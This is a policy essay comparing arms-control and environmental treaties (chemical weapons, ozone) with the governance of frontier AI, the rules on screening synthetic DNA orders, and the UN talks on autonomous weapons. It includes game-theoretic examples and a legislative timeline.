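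Chemical companies helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention acceptable. The American industry's trade association supported the treaty, advised on the inspection rules and found plants for trial inspections. Its member companies made their money from other products and disliked being associated with poison gas. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because countries in the treaty had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it three years after it took effect. The US Senate approved ratification five days before the treaty took effect.

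On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its chemical weapons stockpile. This completed the destruction of all the stockpiles that treaty members had declared, which OPCW (2023) put at 72,304.34 tonnes. The treaty's deadline was 2007, or 2012 with the longest extension allowed. Russia also missed the deadline, finishing in 2017. But inspectors were at the destruction plants throughout, so other members could tell whether a country that was late was cheating or just slow.

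### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It joined under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, in which a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building and killed about 43 people. Even after this attack, no state requested a challenge inspection, which Greengarden calls "uncharted territory". OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force. In 2021 the members penalised Syria mildly for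 its chemical attacks on civilians by suspending its voting rights.

The deception ended only when the government fell in December 2024. The new authorities cooperated, and in July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). In August, thirteen years after Syria's first declaration, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

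The Russian cases involved far smaller amounts. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The general ban already covered Novichok, but the schedules did not name it. Members, including Russia, agreed to add it. The change took effect on 7 June 2020 and appears in the text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent. He survived, but died in prison in 2024. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and a chemical that it believes killed Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain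 Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Inspectors who measure chemicals in tonnes make it much harder to keep a secret stockpile large enough for a war, which was the main worry in 1993. But they have little chance of finding the few grams that an assassin needs. Inspections for germs would have the same weakness, because a small amount is always enough to do harm.

### Why chemistry got inspections and biology did not

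Several differences between the two fields made the chemical talks easier.

- An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and nerve agent does not reproduce, so material balances work far better than they do with bacteria.
- Nerve agents leave distinctive traces. Chemists found the remains of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq almost four years after an attack in 1988. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, so finding it proves less.
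- Managed access protects a chemical company fairly well, because it can cover a control panel. A biotechnology company's secret may be the organism itself, which a visitor could carry off on a swab.
- Chemical manufacturers worked with the negotiators, unlike the drug companies.
- Both superpowers held huge, ageing chemical stockpiles, and each wanted to watch the other destroy its own. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American stock in 1985. The United States had no germ weapons left to trade when it considered the biological protocol in 2001.
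- The chemical talks ended in 1992, soon after Moscow had begun to accept foreign inspectors and while relations were unusually good.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the first two differences reduce the openness needed to catch cheating, and the third increases the openness a state can tolerate. Chemistry is probably not the whole explanation, however. The United States proposed very intrusive challenge inspections in 1984 but had become less keen on them by 1991, much as it did with missiles. If the talks had lasted another ten years, the chemical treaty might well have lost its inspectors too.

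### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so every country benefits when others cut their emissions, even if it makes no cuts itself.

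The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only that richer members halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. But after a scientific review, members can adjust the protocol to tighten the limits on any substance it already controls. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, an adjustment can pass with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. By 1992 members had used such adjustments to bring the end of CFC use in richer countries forward to 1996. Adding a new substance still takes an amendment, which each state must ratify.

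From 1990 members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries. The import ban could extend to products that contained CFCs. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member, its consumption counted as 100 tonnes, not 80. A non-member that could prove it was meeting the treaty's limits could trade like a member.

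Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got ten extra years to comply. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered the agreed extra costs of switching. Under the treaty, a developing country that cannot comply because this money has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the members may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider its case.

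All this was easier because CFCs had substitutes, or soon would. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also lists other conditions that helped, including a danger that was easy to explain, strong scientific agreement, and benefits that most countries expected to exceed the costs. Acting alone would have been worthwhile for some influential states.

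The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Members report their own figures, and scientists who sample the atmosphere provide an independent check. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The delay of about six years was tolerable because a damaged ozone layer recovers over decades and no country could gain a decisive lead by secretly making foam with a banned chemical. Scientists advising the members projected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

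### Barrett on treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to punish a state for breaking a treaty or refusing to join one. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Its terms must make each state prefer to join rather than stay out, and to comply rather than cheat. The other members must also be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

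A small invented example shows how trade restrictions can do this. Suppose ten equal countries each decide whether to join. Cutting emissions costs a country 2 more than it gains from its own cuts, and it benefits from the others' cuts either way, so nobody joins. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each trading partner is worth 0.5. If k of the other nine have joined, a newcomer pays 2 and loses its trade with the 9 − k outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the k members. Joining is the better choice if

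2 + 0.5(9 − k) < 0.5k, or k > 6.5.

Once seven of the ten states have joined, the other three will want to follow. A payment of 1 to each newcomer lowers that threshold from seven to six. If the cuts cost 5, the remaining states won't want to join, however many others have. The Montreal negotiators dealt with the problem of the first few joiners by having the treaty take effect only once at least eleven states, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

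Refusing to trade with outsiders also hurts treaty members, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett argues that leakage makes it credible. If members cut production and outsiders don't, factories and sales move to the outsiders, which gives members their own reasons to close their markets.

Barrett argues that the threat that keeps countries in the treaty also deters cheating. A member can leave lawfully, so the worst breach the others need to deter is a member behaving like a non-member. If the threat is strong enough to keep a country in, a milder version will deter smaller breaches, and milder threats are easier to believe. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and he reports that this worked.

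India is good evidence that the treaty's terms changed countries' decisions. It had planned to expand CFC production and at first resisted joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and richer countries promised to help pay for the switch. The evidence is weaker for the United States, which had good reason to cut its own CFC use anyway. Trade terms probably did more to bring in later members than to get the treaty started.

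Barrett does not think the method works everywhere. Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because the punishments needed to deter free riders are then too heavy to be credible. Climate change is his main example, since almost every product involves emissions and the sanctions would have to cover most of world trade. He also warns that a treaty with full membership may require little of its members. In his view, the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty should have asked what they could enforce before they bargained over targets.

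### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues explain such treaties differently. In their view, experts can warn for years without result, until a disaster makes inaction too damaging and weakens the states and companies that had blocked a rule. They expect binding AI rules to become possible in the same way. They examine three crises in detail.

Their main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The crisis hit all the large economies at once, its causes were fairly clear, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to act. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but produced little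 international governance, because no institution had the authority to respond. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the later Pandemic Agreement left critical commitments missing or non-binding.

Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early warning of accidents and one on assistance.

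Crises can also produce bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a crisis usually leads to rules of some kind, but that these may be badly designed and are imposed on states that had no say in them, as happened to poorer countries after the 2008 financial crisis. The opportunity to agree rules after a crisis is short, so they want governments to draft treaties in advance.

The evidence does not establish that durable regimes usually follow a crisis. All three detailed cases begin with one, so they can show what happens after a crisis but not how often states agree without one. Basel III, the best of the results, is a voluntary international standard rather than a treaty, and countries make it binding through their own laws. Chernobyl, which gets the least attention, is the only one of the four cases that quickly produced new treaties.

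The Chemical Weapons Convention partly fits the thesis. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, including one that killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, gave the talks urgency. But diplomats had been working on the text for years, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much. Syria's accession in 2013 fits the thesis much better, and it also supports the warning about haste.

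The ozone treaty fits less well. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the framework convention on which the protocol rests. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists did not establish that CFCs had caused it until after the protocol's signing in September 1987, so governments had acted mainly on a forecast. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate, as an example of a draft that was ready years before states would accept it. No sudden disaster prompted them to accept it. A crisis seems to speed up agreement where the other conditions are already good, but COVID-19 suggests that it may not do so where they are poor.

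### Which conditions hold for AI and gene synthesis

The two treaties largely shared five conditions. Gene synthesis here means making DNA to order, and the limit discussed is a duty to check orders and customers.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Frontier AI | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States give up little | Yes, they had other weapons | Yes, substitutes were coming | No | Yes |
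| Others can detect large breaches | Yes, through inspections | Yes, through air samples | Partly | Partly |
| Staying out costs trade | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Possible |
| Leading companies want a common rule | Mostly | Yes, by 1987 | Divided | Mostly |
| Rivals agree about the harm | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |

Frontier AI does worst on the first condition, the availability of a substitute. Armies had other ways to fight and refrigerator makers had other gases, but a government that gives up the most capable AI models has no equivalent substitute. A narrower ban, such as one on particular military uses, would require governments to give up less but would be harder to check than a general limit on computing power.

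Trade pressure is also a poor fit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has already carried out much of the threat without tying it to any treaty. It could offer to relax the controls if China accepted limits, but it would first have to want limits on itself. Barrett's mechanism depends on a growing group of members that outsiders need as customers. Such a group is unlikely to form unless both dominant powers join at the start, because there are only two and each can manage without the other's approval.

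Regulating gene synthesis looks more like regulating ozone-depleting chemicals. Screening leaves almost all legitimate orders untouched, and companies that already pay for it would like their competitors to pay too. Countries that require screening could refuse DNA from suppliers that don't screen, much as the ozone treaty's members refused CFCs from non-members. But violations would be hard to detect, because a short piece of dangerous DNA is easy to ship and laboratories can increasingly make their own on a benchtop machine.

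## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a gene synthesis company and receive the DNA by post. The company builds the molecule chemically, so the customer needs no sample of the organism the gene came from. Laboratories order synthetic DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests, industrial enzymes and much ordinary research. Some make DNA on their own premises with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Official texts usually refer to "synthetic nucleic acids", which also include RNA.

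In 2002 American researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so locking up samples of a virus no longer fully controlled who could have it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what companies and the federal government have done since as a progression of reactive steps. The main one is screening, in which the supplier checks an order before filling it. Most large suppliers screen voluntarily, and no major power yet has a law requiring all of them to.

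### The two checks

A company first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A trained person usually reviews anything the software flags. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

A match in the first check is seldom a reason to refuse the order. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine developers have to work with pieces of the dangerous ones. The treaty ban on biological weapons depends on purpose. The company can tell little about purpose from a sequence, so it has to judge that from the customer.

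### The American rules

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first federal guidance in 2010, a voluntary framework for companies selling double-stranded DNA. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, already had its own protocol, which was stricter in one respect. The federal method relied on the single closest match to an order. Consortium members had a person assess the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

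The guidance stood for thirteen years until the government revised it in October 2023. In the Federal Register (2023), the government explained that benchtop machines had become common and that laboratories could easily convert one type of nucleic acid into another. The new version from HHS (2023) covered all types and addressed buyers as well as sellers, but its standards were still recommendations.

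On 29 April 2024 the White House tied federal research funding to screening. From late April 2025, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was due to require anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screened. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

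The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026) points out. Federally funded researchers may now buy synthetic nucleic acids and synthesisers only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance, but NIST will now test them. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers broke the rules. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

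The policy is a condition of federal grants, so it doesn't bind a company or laboratory that takes no federal money. A supplier that serves both funded and unfunded customers may screen them all, but it doesn't have to. A later administration can rewrite the policy without Congress. NIST may also not get the funding its work depends on, a worry Drew Endy of Stanford raised in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Endy still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

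Only Congress can cover everyone, and three bills are before it.

- The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would apply to anyone selling synthetic nucleic acids or synthesisers to buyers in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to write the rules. Inspectors would test suppliers at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.
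- A House bill with a similar aim, introduced on 31 August, is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).
- The House passed a third bill in July, but it only tells NIST to develop voluntary standards, as the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* explains.

All three bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they become law first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the next Congress to merge the two that would make screening mandatory and pass the combined bill early. Commerce's rules would then be due in 2028.

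In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Opposition from industry therefore does not explain the delay. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds support in both parties, and names congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Distrust of China or Russia, which strongly shaped the talks on biological weapons, seems to have played little part here.

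### Rules elsewhere

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 for all suppliers and users operating there. The government said that wider access to synthetic nucleic acids "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". It has since become more worried. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government was considering a law that would make laboratories verify their customers and report suspicious activity.

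The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would impose screening duties on companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids or synthesisers in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes binding. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes current practice in Europe as uneven and compares mandatory regulation with voluntary guidance and conditions on EU research funding.

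China has had a Biosecurity Law since April 2021. It requires buyers to register certain listed equipment and biological materials so that the authorities can trace them, and it bars individuals from owning these items. The law itself contains no express duty to screen DNA orders, but some large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium and follow its protocol.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | When it applies |
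| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US policy of November 2026 | Yes, as a condition of funding | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers certified to serve them | In stages, fully from October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Not yet law | Anyone selling to buyers in the US | Rules due a year after enactment |
| UK guidance | No | Suppliers and users operating in the UK | Since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Not yet law | Companies selling in the EU | After adoption |
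| China's Biosecurity Law | Yes, but with no express duty to screen | Biotechnology work in China | Since April 2021 |
| ISO 20688-2 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Suppliers that adopt it | Since 2024 |
| Consortium protocol | Only as a condition of membership | Member companies | Since 2009 |

ISO 20688-2, a technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for making synthetic genes, includes screening. The American and Chinese national standards bodies both belong to ISO, so the standard gives the two countries a shared text without a treaty. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards.

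Voluntary standards can also gain force when customers adopt them. California's public universities have given their buyers a list of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that it is undecided how the consortium will fit its protocol to the new federal policy.

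An international rule might also come from the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Heron and Millett, 2026) discusses putting screening into practice under the convention, for example through a statement on synthetic nucleic acids. The convention's members have struggled over single words, so a statement is probably as much as they could agree on soon.

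### Why 80 per cent coverage is not 80 per cent protection

The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, though the figure is old and hard to check. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Neither figure measures the share of dangerous orders that screening would stop.

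Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and refuse every dangerous one. A buyer with bad intentions does not know which suppliers screen, so he picks one at random. His first order fails with probability 0.8, but he can then try another supplier. If there are many suppliers, the chance that n orders in a row all fail is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three orders and 11 per cent for ten. A buyer who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

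Raising coverage to 95 per cent would still leave a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten orders succeeds.

What happens after a refusal matters a great deal. Let r be the probability that a refusal leads the authorities to stop the buyer. Each order then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability 0.2, it gets the buyer stopped with probability 0.8r, or the buyer tries again. The persistent buyer's overall chance of success is

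0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8r).

With 80 per cent screening coverage, a buyer has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining the DNA if a quarter of refusals lead to the buyer being stopped, and a 33 per cent chance if half do. Protection, the chance that the buyer is stopped, reaches 80 per cent only if every refusal ends the attempt. If a quarter of refusals do, raising coverage from 80 to 95 per cent lifts protection from 50 to about 83 per cent. Coverage and reporting therefore work much better together than either does alone.

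The example understates the effect of screening in one respect, since many people would give up after one refusal or never order at all for fear of being reported. It also overstates the effect by assuming that screening never misses anything. Still, it explains why flagged orders go straight to federal authorities such as the FBI under the new American policy. The Senate bill would go further by setting up a shared system to which suppliers could submit information on worrying orders without exposing their customers' secrets.

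Borders make the problem worse. A country that screens perfectly at home still depends on every country whose suppliers can reach its enemies.

### The cost of screening alone

Imagine a supplier that makes a profit of $10 on each order and would have to spend $3 per order on screening. If all its competitors screen too, prices rise by about $3 and customers bear the cost. If it screens alone, it can either absorb the cost and lose 30 per cent of its profit, or raise its price by $3, which is worse for it if more than 30 per cent of its orders go elsewhere. Screening also delays some orders and requires the supplier to ask customers awkward questions, so the supplier may lose business even at the old price.

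The safety benefit of screening goes to everyone, since a pandemic would hurt a firm's customers and its competitors' customers alike. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with firms in place of states, and the preamble to the new American policy describes responsible firms having to compete with those that skip safeguards. Unlike states, firms can ask a government to bind all of them at once, as the DNA makers who signed the June letter did. Self-interest may shape what they ask for, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks.

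A government faces a similar problem if its law covers only suppliers in its own country, since buyers can order from abroad and domestic firms lose the sales. The Senate bill partly avoids this by covering anyone who sells to American buyers, wherever the seller is. Hopkins argues that such conditions on market access could spread screening worldwide through economic incentives, without multilateral diplomacy.

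How far the effect spreads depends on whether the rule covers all of a supplier's orders or only those from the United States. Suppose a foreign supplier has the same costs, so that screening costs it $3 per order and losing the American market costs it $10 per American order. If it must screen all its orders worldwide to sell in the United States, it will comply if Americans place more than 30 per cent of them. If the rule covers only American orders, it will screen only those, since $3 is less than $10. The worldwide rule could change practice abroad, but it would also drive suppliers with few American customers out of the American market, and a buyer refused elsewhere would look for those suppliers.

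### AI protein design as a test of the rules

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past some of the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team told the software makers before publishing, and the makers improved their tools. The upgraded tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work. The designs existed only on computers, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that someone would have to make and test such a design to learn whether it works.

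The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most screening software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, so it can miss AI-designed sequences unlike anything in nature. A better test would predict what a sequence does. In 2023, HHS recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as the science allowed. The Senate bill would direct NIST to research models that predict function from sequence.

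The repair went well as an emergency measure. A small group of people who knew each other fixed the software without waiting for a government, far faster than any of the rules in the table could have changed. But no law required suppliers to install the improved version, or to have any screening software at all.

A binding rule has to keep up with this sort of change without new legislation each time. The Senate bill would require Commerce to review its rules at least every two years and let it add sequences to the official list provisionally. The executive policy requires a review at least every four years. Both schedules are slow compared with progress in AI. Joshua and colleagues, at a funder that has championed screening, write that technical advances in the six months before November 2026 had already forced changes to their strategy. They are optimistic about the fixes under way but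 concede that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they might give it a lower priority.

The new policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. This is defensible because a design is harmless until someone makes it, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than copies of design software. But it also makes the policy depend heavily on one checkpoint.

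### Objections

Cost is the oldest complaint about screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which introduced a shared screening tool called the Common Mechanism, lists the expense of developing tools among the main barriers to adoption. Shared software removes part of that expense but not the staff time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王, expects the American policy to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers.

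Screening staff spend much of their time on false alarms. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and the software catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, those would take about 5,000 hours, or three full-time jobs, which an industry can afford. The greater danger may be that reviewers stop looking carefully when they see a thousand innocent orders for each malicious one. The Senate bill would allow quicker review for universities and other institutions with good records, exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and offer suppliers help with ambiguous results.

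Benchtop machines are a harder problem because no supplier sees what a laboratory prints for itself. The new American policy requires a machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But this requirement applies to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many are already in use. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy those back or exchange them. Joshua and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

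Gronvall also objects that synthesis is only one way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too. Supporters of screening can agree with this, since screening and preparedness compete only slightly for money.

There is little evidence that screening prevents attacks, because biological attacks are very rare with or without it and nobody can count the people it has deterred. Its defenders usually argue from expected costs. To take invented figures, if screening cost the world $200 million a year and a man-made pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, screening would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 50,000. This argument depends on screening being able to achieve a reduction of that size, so it won't persuade someone who thinks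 capable attackers would find another route. It still shows how small the effect needs to be, and it supports a cheap rule that covers every supplier better than one that applies only through federal grants.

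## Autonomous weapons talks under a consensus rule

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention. As in the talks on biological weapons, they can decide nothing if one state objects. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a five-day conference, 128 states agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

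About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). A campaign group's count of 98 includes states that are only open to negotiating. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that wants new law said the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse", which seems a fair summary.

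### From discussion to draft

The states in these talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, a framework treaty with five protocols on particular types of weapon, such as mines and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want a sixth protocol.

After two years of informal meetings, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 that all of them could join. In 2023 they gave it a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group could therefore write rules without deciding whether they would form a treaty or a guideline. This kept opponents of a treaty in the talks, and it also meant they risked little by agreeing to any one paragraph of the text.

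In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026 (Northeast Herald, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). By March 2026, the group was still working on its non-binding text. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, warned that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

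The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text. Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, writes that members managed to agree on a definition and some basic principles. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the same report heavily watered down. Both may be right, since members could have reached agreement by removing what some of them disliked.

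### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Most proposals would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Those laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. The ban would stop a state from using a drone in a village if the drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be legal, perhaps with limits on where and for how long the crew may leave it in automatic mode.

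A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully might add nothing, because using them is already illegal. The UN and the Red Cross want to go further. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes their two proposed bans, one on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and one on weapons that target people. The second would change the law, because it would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot.

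The definition is also contentious because it determines which systems any rule covers. In December 2025 the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) provisionally agreed on a definition in its *Rolling text* (2025). It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that picks targets for a soldier to approve would fall outside this definition, even if the soldier spends only a few seconds on each one. Armies would resist a broader definition more, because it would cover systems they already rely on.

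The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launching a weapon, while control suggests being able to supervise or stop it after launch. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that both countries objected to references to human control at an earlier session. The American and Chinese leaders have lately endorsed human control of military decisions, but in terms too general to settle this dispute.

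### What the military powers want

The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the expert group that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. At the November conference it favoured voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. Jurist cites a 2024 Russian paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also regards existing law as sufficient, and India has called a binding instrument premature.

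China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its papers would ban only weapons that have five features together. The weapon must be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban defined this way would barely restrict China and would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

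Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, show how positions have moved. Russia and India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution, but the United States switched to opposing it, along with Russia and a few others. The number of states asking for a treaty grew over the same period.

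### The last night of the conference

Russia blocked the agenda when the November conference opened on the Monday, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Løvold tracked the wording of the main proposal through the week.

| When | What the proposal would have members do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in square brackets and weaker alternatives beside it |
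| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Løvold favours a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private. But Thöni confirmed the last change of verb to the news agency AFP, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and diplomats told Reuters they had spent hours on a few words.

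Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This is a strong position under a consensus rule, because a delegate who has no authority to agree cannot bargain, and the others can only keep weakening the text until he stops objecting.

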